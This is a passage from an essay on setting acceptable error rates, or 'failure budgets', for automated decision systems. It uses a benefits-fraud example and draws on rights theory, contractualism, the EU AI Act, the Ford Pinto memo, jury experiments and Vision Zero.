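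| What the agency does | Reported failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Counts every wrongful flag | 4 |
| Counts only flags that claimants overturn on appeal (60 people) | 0.6 |
| Counts each of five automated checks per claim as a separate decision | 0.8 |
| Re-examines only 100 claims and finds no wrongful flag | 0 |

The same 400 people are harmed whichever count is used, but only the accurate count shows a breach. The agency could lower the appeals figure further by making its appeal form longer.

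Collecting less data is especially tempting because it also saves money. If 400 of 100,000 claims are wrongly flagged, a random sample of 100 claims has a 67% chance of containing no wrongful flags. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company can then treat the probability of harm as zero. They mention using the upper end of the plausible range as a more cautious choice. By the rule of three, a sample of 100 claims with no wrongful flags is compatible with a rate of 30 per 1,000, far above the agency's ceiling. If the agency had to keep that upper figure within its budget, collecting less data would make its result worse.

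An operator can also repeat a test until the system passes by chance. A system exactly at its 0.1% ceiling has a 5% chance of producing a sample of 3,000 with no failures. If the operator draws 14 such samples, it has about an even chance of getting at least one clean result, which it can publish while discarding the others. To prevent this, an operator can register its sample size, definitions and grading method with an outsider before the test and agree to publish every result.

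## Is it coherent to set an acceptable rate for wrongs?

Suppose the benefits agency counts its wrongful fraud flags honestly and stays within its ceiling of 1 per 1,000 claims. In four weeks it examines 100,000 claims and accuses 100 honest people. Each of the 100 can still object that the agency wronged them, and that treating everyone else properly doesn't make up for it.

### Rights belong to each person

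The best-known version of this objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated rights as side constraints, limits that people must respect no matter how much good would come from breaking them. He based these limits on people's capacity to plan their own lives and act on their plans (Essential Scholars, 2022). On this view, the agency can't excuse 100 false accusations by pointing to the money it saves taxpayers, because it harms the accused for other people's benefit without their consent.

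The agency could offer to pay them. Nozick considers a society where people may harm each other as long as they compensate their victims in full. He argues against it because everyone would be afraid, but only those who were harmed would be paid. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky, but would be nervous for weeks if a stranger said, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000."

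Compensating people afterwards also tends to cost less than getting their consent first, because someone who needs consent has to bargain for it, and the other side can hold out for a share of the gain.

This argument fits fraud flags well. Nozick notes that people may dread pain, humiliation and disgrace even when they expect compensation, but that he wouldn't spend a month worrying that someone might take his car if he knew he would be compensated. A claimant might likewise accept a two-day delay if the agency paid interest, but not a letter accusing her of fraud. A budget for delays would then be much easier to justify than a budget for accusations.

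Nozick also saw a weakness in the argument. People who grew up with random attacks might learn not to fear them, and fear would then no longer explain why the attacks should be illegal. Claimants used to automated accusations might not fear them either, but that wouldn't make the accusations fair.

### Dignity has no unit

Lawyers also object that people disagree about what to count. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, call this "normative ambiguity". Privacy, for example, can mean anonymity, control over one's own data, or the freedom to develop a personality without being watched. Engineers have good measures of anonymity, so an operator may set its ceiling on losses of anonymity and ignore the other meanings. People in the organisation may then come to think of privacy as anonymity.

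Human dignity is the hardest case for setting an acceptable rate. Orwat and colleagues argue that it can't be expressed in numbers or traded against other rights. They also point out that a regulator who sets a limit for a workplace chemical can study the dose at which people fall ill. Research can likewise show what causes an AI system to discriminate, but not how much discrimination is acceptable.

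A failure budget avoids part of this criticism. Under a cost-benefit test, the agency would have to decide what a person's dignity is worth in pounds, but it can count 100 false accusations without doing so. Orwat and colleagues also object to accepting any rate, however. They argue that accepting that a certain percentage of people will face a risk to their fundamental rights means accepting that those people lack "equal moral worth".

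That conclusion seems too strong when everyone faces the same small risk, because the agency hasn't ranked anyone below anyone else. It is much more convincing when the agency can predict that most of the errors will affect immigrants.

European law allows limits on most rights, though not on dignity. A limit must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the core of the right intact. It is necessary only if no less intrusive method is available. An agency that wrongly flags 400 people when an affordable check would cut that to 100 would struggle to justify the 300 avoidable errors. Its ceiling might allow 400, but staying within a ceiling doesn't show that the errors were necessary.

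### The errors that courts accept

The case for setting a number starts with institutions that few people want to abolish even though they make harmful mistakes. Courts convict some innocent people, doctors miss some cancers, and police arrest some suspects who turn out to be innocent. In the 18th century, the English jurist William Blackstone even gave a ratio for the courts' errors, writing that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer".

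Taken literally, Blackstone's ratio sets a threshold for conviction. Suppose a court has 11 defendants, each with a 10 in 11 chance of being guilty. On average, acquitting them all frees ten guilty people and saves one innocent person, which is the trade Blackstone accepted. A court that followed the ratio would therefore convict only when it was more than about 91% sure (10 ÷ 11). Meta requires more certainty, 95%, before it bans an advertiser.

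Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer doesn't limit how many innocent people go to prison. If the police brought ten times as many doubtful cases, a court could apply the same standard of proof and convict ten times as many innocent people. The maxim is therefore a precedent for weighing one kind of error against another, but not for a failure budget.

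The ratio also doesn't carry over to other fields. As Orwat and colleagues point out, criminal courts usually try hardest to avoid false positives, while doctors usually worry more about false negatives.

Some philosophers reject such trade-offs. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, replies that a court would never convict anyone if it required absolute certainty. With any lower standard, it is virtually certain to punish some innocent people over the years, and whoever sets it up knows this. Anscombe's rule would then seem to forbid criminal courts altogether.

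A defender of Anscombe could answer that no judge knowingly punishes an innocent person, because each judge believes the defendant is guilty. This answer also explains how a court can tolerate errors without approving of them. No appeal court would uphold a wrongful conviction just because there had been fewer than usual that year. A failure budget can work the same way if it governs only whether the system keeps running. The 100 people the agency wrongly accused within its budget should get the same apology, correction and compensation as the 101st.

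Refusing to set an acceptable number of errors doesn't eliminate them. In *What's an acceptable number of failures?*, an essay that draws on teaching senior leaders about AI, Eden points out that an operator can easily avoid false positives by giving every case a negative result. A fraud agency that did this would flag nobody and miss every fraud. Likewise, a social network that insists on catching all abuse must accept blocking more innocent posts. A minister who says that even one false accusation is unacceptable may sound stricter than one who accepts 100, but the first minister's agency could be making 400 if it never counts them.

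The comparison with courts is limited, though, because a society needs some way to try people for crimes but may not need a particular fraud model. Orwat and colleagues complain that people who argue over which measure of fairness to use have already assumed the system should be used. The agency would have to show that the software does something worthwhile that caseworkers could not do with fewer or less harmful errors.

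### When small risks add up

Someone who believes that certain acts are always wrong still has to decide what to do when unsure whether an act is one of them. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he means to kill them.

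Huemer describes three possible rules for such cases and finds a problem with each.

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Never take any risk of committing the wrong | Almost every act carries some risk, if only of breaking a forgotten promise |
| Avoid the act only if it is certain to be wrong | Almost nothing is certain, so the rule never applies |
| Avoid the act if the risk is above a threshold | Small risks that each pass can add up to one that fails |

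The threshold rule, which permits an action if its chance of wronging someone is below a set limit, is the only rule people could live by, and a failure budget resembles it. Suppose the limit is 2%, and an AI agent takes ten actions that each have a 1% chance of wronging someone. Each action passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongs someone is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, almost five times the limit. Huemer thinks the rule therefore breaks a principle most people would accept, that if it is fine to do each of two things whether or not you do the other, it is fine to do both.

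The agent's operator could apply the limit to all ten actions combined, but it would then have to decide which actions to group. A company could also get around the limit by splitting one product into ten.

A failure budget deals with part of this problem, because the operator states in advance what it counts and over what period. But a ceiling on the rate doesn't limit the total number of wrongs or the risk to someone who makes many claims, which adds up as it did for the frequent chatbot users in the first section. If rights belong to persons, the operator should limit the risk to each person over a year as well as the risk per claim. Even that would leave out the risks the same person faces from banks, employers and other agencies, which no single operator can add up.

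Any particular threshold is also hard to justify. Nozick observed that people who believe in rights think stealing even a penny violates them. If even a tiny harm counts, it is unclear why a tiny probability of harm should not. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, replies that a theory can treat a small chance of a large harm differently from a small harm. But he agrees that a theory of rights gives no basis for choosing the threshold.

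These problems are most serious for someone who thinks that an act goes from permissible to absolutely forbidden at exactly 2%. The agency can instead treat its ceiling as the point at which it has promised to act, without thinking that the 101st false accusation is a worse wrong than the hundredth. The RADE framework's ceilings for severe harms are closer to absolute limits, since no profit can justify exceeding them.

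### A fair system of risks

Hansson suggests starting from the person at risk instead of the size of the risk. Everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others, but good enough reasons can override it. He then looks for a rule to determine when they do, and improves it step by step.

| It is acceptable to put people at risk if | Problem |
|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh the risk | The benefits may all go to other people |
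| The benefits to each person at risk outweigh it | Hardly anyone could drive, since a stranger's trip does a pedestrian no good |
| The risk is part of a social system that benefits each person at risk | One class could do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than outside society |
| That system is also fair | Someone has to decide what is fair |

The third rule allows people to exchange risks. Two neighbours who drive endanger each other, but both are better off than if neither could drive. The exchange can involve different things, such as living near one factory and buying the products of another. The last rule is the one Hansson proposes, though he calls it preliminary.

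The benefits agency would have trouble meeting this rule. An honest claimant takes the risk of a false accusation, while the savings go to the agency and taxpayers. She might benefit a little if less fraud makes the public more willing to pay for benefits. To give her a clearer advantage, the agency could use the software to pay most claims within a day, reverse mistakes quickly and compensate the people it wrongly accuses. A lender might find the rule easier to meet if its software lowered interest rates for every borrower, though the people it wrongly refused would get nothing from that.

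The main strength of Hansson's rule is that an operator has to justify the risk to the person who bears it. Its weakness is that almost any risk can look acceptable if the "system" is defined broadly enough. The agency could argue, for example, that claimants are better off overall because AI also improves their medical care. The rule specifies what the agency owes claimants before it sets a ceiling, but not whether the ceiling should be 1 per 1,000 or 1 per 10,000.

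### What each person could accept beforehand

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. It doesn't allow many small benefits to outweigh one person's large loss, so no number of cured headaches would justify letting someone die. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this theory to risk by asking how good a policy looks to each person before anyone knows who will be unlucky.

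*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the idea with one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, but 1,000 known children are certain to die |

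Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, Ann, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 to her on average (0.999 × 10), so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it over vaccine 1. The same is true of every other child. About 1,000 of them will die, but we can tell their parents that vaccine 2 was the best choice for each child at the time. We couldn't say that to the parents of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 can't help. Frick therefore prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, although vaccines 2 and 3 cause about the same number of deaths.

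The best argument for a failure budget that respects individuals is that each person could accept the risk. A patient could accept software that misreads 1 X-ray in 1,000 if the alternative were a radiologist who misreads 10 in 1,000, as long as her X-ray was no more likely to be misread than anyone else's.

### Random errors and repeated ones

Some AI errors are more like vaccine 3. Suppose 10,000 honest people each make one benefit claim a month, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the claims. The errors might fall on people at random, or on the same 100 people every month because their earnings are irregular.

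| | Random errors | Same people every month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags in a year | About 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People wrongly flagged at least once | About 1,136 | 100 |
| People wrongly flagged three or more times | About 2 | 100 |

Under a ceiling on wrongful flags per claim, two systems with the same error rate count as equal, even if one spreads its errors across many people and the other mostly harms the same 100. A ceiling on the number of people affected would even favour the second system, since it harms fewer people. But most people can recover from one mistaken letter, while someone who gets 12 in a year could lose their home. The 100 people also have no reason to accept the second system in advance, because they get nearly all of its errors.

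One budget can't cover both kinds of error, so the agency also needs a ceiling on how often it may wrong the same person, with a stricter consequence for exceeding it. For example, it might require a caseworker to handle all of a person's claims after the first wrongful flag. The hiring software from pymetrics would have needed a similar ceiling, since some applicants weren't recommended for any of the ten positions they applied for.

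The agency could object that it doesn't know in advance who the 100 people are. Rüger argues that this shouldn't matter. He imagines that doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 whom a vaccine can't help, but then lose the records. The vaccine still can't help those children. Yet on Frick's view it becomes acceptable, because each child now seems to have only a 0.1% chance of being among them.

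Rüger makes the same point with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either kill one hostage or injure the other 25, leaving each of them with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is the one who would die, contractualists say to save her. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage could be the one who would die, so each has an average prospect of about 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he injures 25. Frick's view therefore favours the killing. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

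His objection matters a great deal for AI because an operator can easily choose not to look. If ignorance made errors acceptable, the agency could make its errors acceptable by never checking whether it kept flagging the same people. Frick allows the excuse only when finding out would demand more than we can reasonably expect of anyone. The agency already keeps a list of the people it has flagged, so it could search for repeated names in minutes.

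*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a different solution, in which a person's complaint shrinks only if the outcome is objectively open, and not merely because nobody knows who the victim will be. This would be a demanding standard for AI. If a fraud model always gives the same claim the same score, the claimant's details determine whether she will be flagged, even before anyone runs the model. Many errors that look random would then give the victim the full complaint of someone who was certain to suffer. The standard may be too demanding, since Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist.

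Frick's view also has trouble explaining why the victims of an acceptable risk should be compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view can't explain this, because everyone already had a good enough reason to accept the risk. Most people would think the agency owes something to an honest woman it accused of fraud, even if her chances were fair. A budget based on prior consent therefore needs a separate promise to put mistakes right.

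### Three ways to combine probability and severity

The EU's AI Act has no formula for combining the probability and severity of a harm. Gasiola and colleagues discuss three readings of the Act's definition of risk, and the same system can fall into different categories depending on the reading.

The simplest is expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harm E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers every harm the system might cause. The table applies this sum to three systems with one possible harm each, using invented figures.

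| System | Harm | Chance per person per year | Severity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-writing tool | A confusing letter | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fraud model | Benefits stopped by mistake | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Police face recognition | Wrongful arrest | 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Face recognition has the lowest expected risk of the three, a tenth of the risk of a tool that writes confusing letters. Gasiola and colleagues point out that expected risk does not adequately capture harms that are rare but extreme.

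The second reading is a balancing analysis. Besides the expected risk, a regulator considers how valuable the system's purpose is, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what the regulation would cost companies and the authorities. It then chooses the lightest category that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. This explains why the Act can treat the same technology differently depending on its use. For example, an employer generally may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, but it may do so for medical or security reasons.

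On the third reading, the regulator first sorts systems by how bad the harm would be, then estimates the probability only for those above a cut-off. With a severity cut-off of 40, it would examine the fraud model and face recognition but not the letter-writing tool. The order matters even if the figures are the same. A regulator that started with probability, using a cut-off of 0.1%, would drop face recognition before considering how bad a wrongful arrest is.

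Gasiola and colleagues think the Act combines balancing with an approach that considers severity first. It bans some uses however unlikely the harm is, and its list of high-risk uses covers areas where a violation would be severe. Probability matters later, when a company can argue that its particular system poses no significant risk and so shouldn't be classed as high-risk. This order also fits the legal view that rights are moral boundaries, and that no purpose can outweigh the harm when a system violates the core of a right.

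The evidence for this reading is mixed. The European Commission hasn't published a method for calculating risk. Some of the bans have exceptions that depend on a system's purpose, which fits balancing better. Gasiola and colleagues also accept that a very low probability could move a system from the banned category to the high-risk one.

Putting severity first misses small harms that add up. A social media post that makes a teenager feel slightly worse would fall below any sensible severity cut-off. Thousands of such posts might seriously damage her mental health, but a regulator that assessed them one at a time would never count how many there were.

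### Ranking harms without pricing them

A regulator that puts severity first still has to measure it. The Commission has said that it can't put a monetary value on the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes value such harms after the fact. According to Gasiola and colleagues, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. But that award doesn't entitle companies to transfer people's data illegally for €400 a time, which would be the kind of permission that Nozick objected to.

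Gasiola and colleagues suggest an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. Court rulings could help build the ranking. If judges decide in one case that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, and in another that this freedom outweighs some other interest, observers can start to rank these interests. The ranking would be rough, because each ruling depends on the facts of its case.

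An ordinal scale is enough for setting separate ceilings. The agency can decide that stopping someone's rent money is worse than delaying it, and set a lower ceiling for stopped payments. But an ordinal scale doesn't specify how many delays are as bad as one stopped payment, so it doesn't justify a single weighted total like Bajaj's. Some proposed scales do make each grade a fixed multiple of the one below. If the grades were worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, eight minor harms would equal one very serious harm, and the operator could again trade one against the other.

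*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using legal reasoning instead of numbers. An operator would imagine increasingly specific uses of its system, identify the rights each use might affect, and decide which should prevail when they conflict. It could revise the answer when new facts came up. For the agency, this might show that checking claims for fraud is legitimate but stopping payments without a hearing is not. It would be less helpful in deciding whether 400 wrongful flags a month are too many. An operator could use this reasoning to decide which failures may have a budget at all, then use numbers to monitor them.

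### Accidents, purposes and patterns

A budget is easiest to defend for accidental errors, such as a misread X-ray. The operator is trying to avoid them, and the people at risk may be better off with the system than without it.

A failure budget can't cover a wrong that is part of a system's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below. These acts differ in more than the probability of hitting someone. Suppose a lender told its software to refuse 1 in 1,000 Black applicants because of their race. Cutting that to 1 in 10,000 would help some applicants, but it wouldn't make the policy acceptable. The software would be working as intended each time, so none of these refusals would count as a failure.

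Many systems fall between these two cases. Some philosophers hold that it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but sometimes permissible to harm them as a side effect, as when a pilot bombs a military target and foresees that some civilians will die. A company whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer could perhaps call the harm a side effect, but the agency stops payments intentionally. Huemer raises this difficulty for any policy of deliberately harming people who are probably guilty but might be innocent. The agency deliberately stops an honest claimant's payments, even if it mistook the claimant for a fraudster by accident. The mistake also stops being accidental if the agency learns which honest people its software keeps flagging and leaves the software running.

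Sometimes the method of assessment may itself be the wrong. Orwat and colleagues describe a Finnish discrimination case about automated credit decisions, in which the tribunal objected both to the use of protected characteristics and to judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. If judging someone that way is wrong in itself, a lender wrongs every applicant it assesses, including those it assesses correctly, and better accuracy won't reduce the number of wrongs. Human loan officers generalise from past customers too, but they can at least ask about an applicant's situation. Measuring error rates can't settle whether this kind of judgement is wrong.

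Inequality between groups may be visible only as a statistical pattern. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 people get the disease instead of 10, but nobody can tell which five are ill because of the chemical. Similarly, nearly 41,000 more applications would have gone forward if pymetrics had recommended every racial group at the same rate, but nobody can tell which ones. A budget that counted only proven wrongs to individuals would therefore record no wrongs here.

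The objection that rights are owed to each person, and so can't be satisfied on average, has less force when the harm is a gap between groups, because nobody could detect the gap without averages. A tolerance above zero also makes sense, since two groups' rates will differ a little by chance even if the software treats everyone alike. It is much harder to defend a gap that persists after the operator has found its cause and could easily fix it.

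## Does writing the number down reduce harm or excuse it?

Suppose the benefits agency writes down its ceiling of 1 wrongful fraud flag per 1,000 claims, and a woman it wrongly accused gets hold of the document. If the agency flagged 4 honest people per 1,000, she can prove that it broke its own rule. If it stayed within the ceiling, she can still prove that it expected to accuse about 100 honest people every four weeks and went ahead anyway. An agency with no written ceiling could claim that it did not foresee the harm.

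### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known warning against writing such numbers down comes from the Ford Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because a cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, had found them unprofitable. The magazine also printed figures from a Ford memo in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

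| | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford wrote the 1973 memo to oppose a fuel-leak standard proposed by the US road safety regulator, an account the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also gives. The memo wasn't about the Pinto's fuel tank. The heading above its figures refers to a rollover test, and the figures cover 12.5 million cars and light trucks, while Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road in 1977 at over 2 million.

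The law professor Gary Schwartz found in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the $200,000 came from the regulator's estimates and that Ford had not used the memo to design the Pinto. The car's overall safety record was about average for its size, although it did worse in rear-end fires. But the popular version has survived. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, still gives the memo's calculation as the reason Ford didn't move the tank.

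The memo also mattered less in court than most people think. In the most famous Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the judge did not let the plaintiffs use it to argue for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The jury still awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. According to the Center for Auto Safety, jurors chose a sum just above Ford's $124 million profit on the Pinto because they believed Ford had known that such injuries were inevitable. The jurors had other evidence of what Ford knew, including its crash tests.

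None of this makes the memo's argument a good one, and anyone can check it because Ford wrote it down. The regulator couldn't have done that if Ford had simply said that the standard cost too much. If the other figures stay the same, the change is worth making once a life is valued at more than about $689,000. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.2 million, about $1.7 million in 1973 prices. Even on Ford's own figures, the cost was only 2.8 times the benefit. Britain's ALARP rule would have required the change with a disproportion factor of 3, but not with a factor of 2.

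### Do jurors punish companies for doing the sum?

Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) tested whether jurors are harder on a company that has analysed a risk. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a car maker that knew a faulty electrical system was causing ten burn deaths a year and decided not to fix it. In some versions, the company had first done a cost-benefit analysis that valued a life at either $800,000 or $4 million.

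*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003), a review of a book that includes the experiment, summarises the punitive awards. A few very large awards distort the geometric mean less than they distort an ordinary average.

| Comparison | Median award | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, compared with no analysis | 10 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| Life valued at $4 million, compared with $800,000 | Nearly 3 times as high | 1.2 times as high |

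The result in the second row is stranger, because the company that placed a higher value on life paid more. Viscusi thinks jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and went above it to send a message. A company that valued a life at $1 million might face an award of $2 million, and one that used $7 million might face $10 million.

The evidence is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests. Feigenson points out that the effect of doing an analysis was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Some participants may also have thought of the Pinto and assumed that this company was just as bad. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the trial presented the analysis.

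Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, objects more broadly to the experiments in the book. Many of the simulated trials were only a few paragraphs long and gave little or no space to the defendant's side. Exxon, an oil company that was fighting a huge punitive award, paid for much of the research. Real punitive awards are also rare. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year from 1989 to 1998, and just over 7% of those, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases.

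But Viscusi counts ten real awards of at least $100 million in cases about cars, and says a company's risk analysis triggered most of them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

These cases can't show that the analysis itself caused the punishment, because each company had also sold a car that jurors thought it should have made safer. They also don't include analyses that led a company to fix the fault, which would seldom end up in court. The experiment better separates the effect of the analysis from that of the unsafe car, but the company in it always left the fault in place. It didn't test how jurors would treat a company that set a limit on harm, kept to it and compensated the victims.

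### Lives for money, or lives for lives

Jurors may be reacting to the idea of exchanging lives for money, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a "taboo trade-off". In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People condemned an administrator who spent it on other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the child but took a long time to decide.

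They reacted differently when he had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant. In that case, taking a long time made him look better, because it showed that he took a terrible choice seriously.

An operator may find it easier to defend a failure budget that balances one harm against another. A social network can explain that catching more threats means wrongly removing more innocent posts. A benefits agency that accepts false accusations to save money is harder to defend. But the agency could describe the savings as "resources for other vulnerable people" without spending any of the money on them. A written budget at least lets outsiders check where the money went.

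RADE sets ceilings on severe harms instead of putting a price on them, but its examples describe those ceilings in words rather than numbers. Abbas and colleagues call the budget for severe errors "extremely low" for a clinical assistant and "moderate" for a research assistant. These words are less likely to shock a jury than "1 in 10,000", but nobody can prove that an operator has exceeded a budget defined this way.

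### What silence costs

GM shows what can happen when a company avoids putting risks in writing. It told staff not to use words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in memos and reports. In 2007 it considered recalling cars whose faulty ignition switches could turn off the engine while the car was moving. GM estimated that the recall would cost about $100 million, but Viscusi found no evidence that anyone estimated how many lives it would save.

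The number of deaths attributed to GM's faulty ignition switch later reached 124. At $9.2 million per death, preventing them would have been worth $1.14 billion, more than 11 times the cost of the recall. Viscusi suspects that GM had learned from earlier verdicts to avoid such calculations, although GM's investigation didn't explain where the company's habits came from. GM still faced a criminal case for concealing the fault, which it agreed to pay $900 million to settle in 2015.

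Viscusi proposes a legal "safe harbour" to make honest analysis safer for companies. If a safety measure failed a cost-benefit test that used the government's value of life, plaintiffs couldn't use the company's analysis against the company. If the measure passed and the company still rejected it, the analysis would have no protection. The safe harbour would not have helped Ford or GM if they had used the modern value. The rule would be hard to apply to a false accusation of fraud, which has no official price. The company would also still supply its own estimates of the risk.

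Santa Clara County's lawsuit against Meta may show how courts treat a technology company's written tolerances. The suit relies partly on Meta's internal cap on the cost of enforcement, but there are no reports so far of a ruling on whether the cap proves wrongdoing.

The most damaging document may be one that sets no limit on harm. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, describes internal assessments that Meta would almost certainly earn more from risky ads than it would pay to settle with regulators. Ford's memo included the people who would burn, though it undervalued them. Meta's comparison left out the victims' losses, although its safety staff had linked its platforms to more than $50 billion of them.

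Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, suggested a better use for a number. Meta could measure how often each advertising agency's clients break the rules, and drop the agencies whose rates stay above a threshold. A leaked copy of that policy would show that Meta expected some scams but had also committed to acting on them.

### Refusing to accept any harm

An operator could avoid the problem by declaring that no failure is acceptable. Sweden's parliament did this for roads in 1997 by adopting Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. The policy makes the people who design and run roads share responsibility for crashes, on the grounds that drivers will always make mistakes.

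Road deaths in Sweden fell 59% between 1997 and 2019, from 541 to 221. In Great Britain, which had no national goal of zero, they fell 51% over the same period, from 3,599 to 1,752. Safer cars and better emergency care helped both countries, so the goal can account for only part of Sweden's progress. The evidence is stronger for some of the measures that came with the goal. For example, Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads to prevent head-on collisions, and deaths on those roads fell by roughly three quarters.

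The goal does little without such measures. Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015, aiming to end traffic deaths by 2025, but annual deaths rose from fewer than 200 in 2015 to more than 300 in 2022.

Sweden's Vision Zero policy treats no road death as acceptable, but it still uses numbers to measure progress. Zero can't work as a failure budget, because Sweden would have to close its roads after the first death each year. Instead, the Swedish authorities investigate every fatal crash to find out what could have prevented it, and they set interim targets. The first target was to halve deaths to about 270 by 2007, but 471 people died that year.

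Hospitals have a similar idea in "never events", serious mistakes, such as operating on the wrong leg, that should not happen if staff follow known precautions. England's National Health Service still records roughly 400 a year. In 2018 it stopped letting funding bodies fine hospitals for these mistakes, partly because fines discouraged staff from reporting them.

Financial penalties haven't worked well in the United States either. In 2008 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain preventable complications. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) found that the policy had no measurable effect on two kinds of infection it covered.

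Changing what staff do has worked better. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) studied intensive care units in Michigan that adopted a short list of precautions for inserting catheters into large veins, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with a specified disinfectant. Within three months, the median unit's infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. The study had no control group, but a drop that large and lasting is unlikely to be due to chance.

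For AI, a limit of "never" makes most sense where an operator can block an action outright. Abbas and colleagues describe a customer service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. If a refund goes out unchecked, the barrier has failed and the operator should find out why, however rarely it happens. No such barrier can stop every wrongful fraud flag, since the agency would have to know in advance which claimants were honest. A minister who promised no wrongful flags would have to switch the software off or break the promise repeatedly.

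### Does a ceiling become an allowance?

Critics of budgets fear that operators will treat the ceiling as harm they are entitled to cause. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres started charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

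A few months of behaviour by parents is weak evidence about companies, and a failure budget with a real consequence differs from a small fine. Meta is a closer example. After a Meta team cut the share of banned ads from China, the company let about 4,000 suspended Chinese agencies return. According to Lazarus, the agencies brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Meta had no failure budget to use up, but it gave up some of its progress when doing so was profitable.

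British construction employers haven't let deaths rise to the rate that the Health and Safety Executive treats as the limit. Their workers die at less than a twentieth of that rate. One reason is probably the duty to keep reducing risk below the limit until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). But employers also face compensation claims, insurance costs and public anger over each death, so this doesn't prove that the duty alone would work for AI.

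When software wrongly accuses someone of fraud, it may cost the agency nothing. The agency could change that by paying compensation for every wrongful flag, starting with the first. If it paid £500 for each, cutting the number from 100 to 60 every four weeks would save £20,000 over that period, even though both figures are within its ceiling. The agency would still need the ceiling, because otherwise it could decide, like the parents in Israel, that the harm was worth the price.

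## Who sets the number now, and who should?

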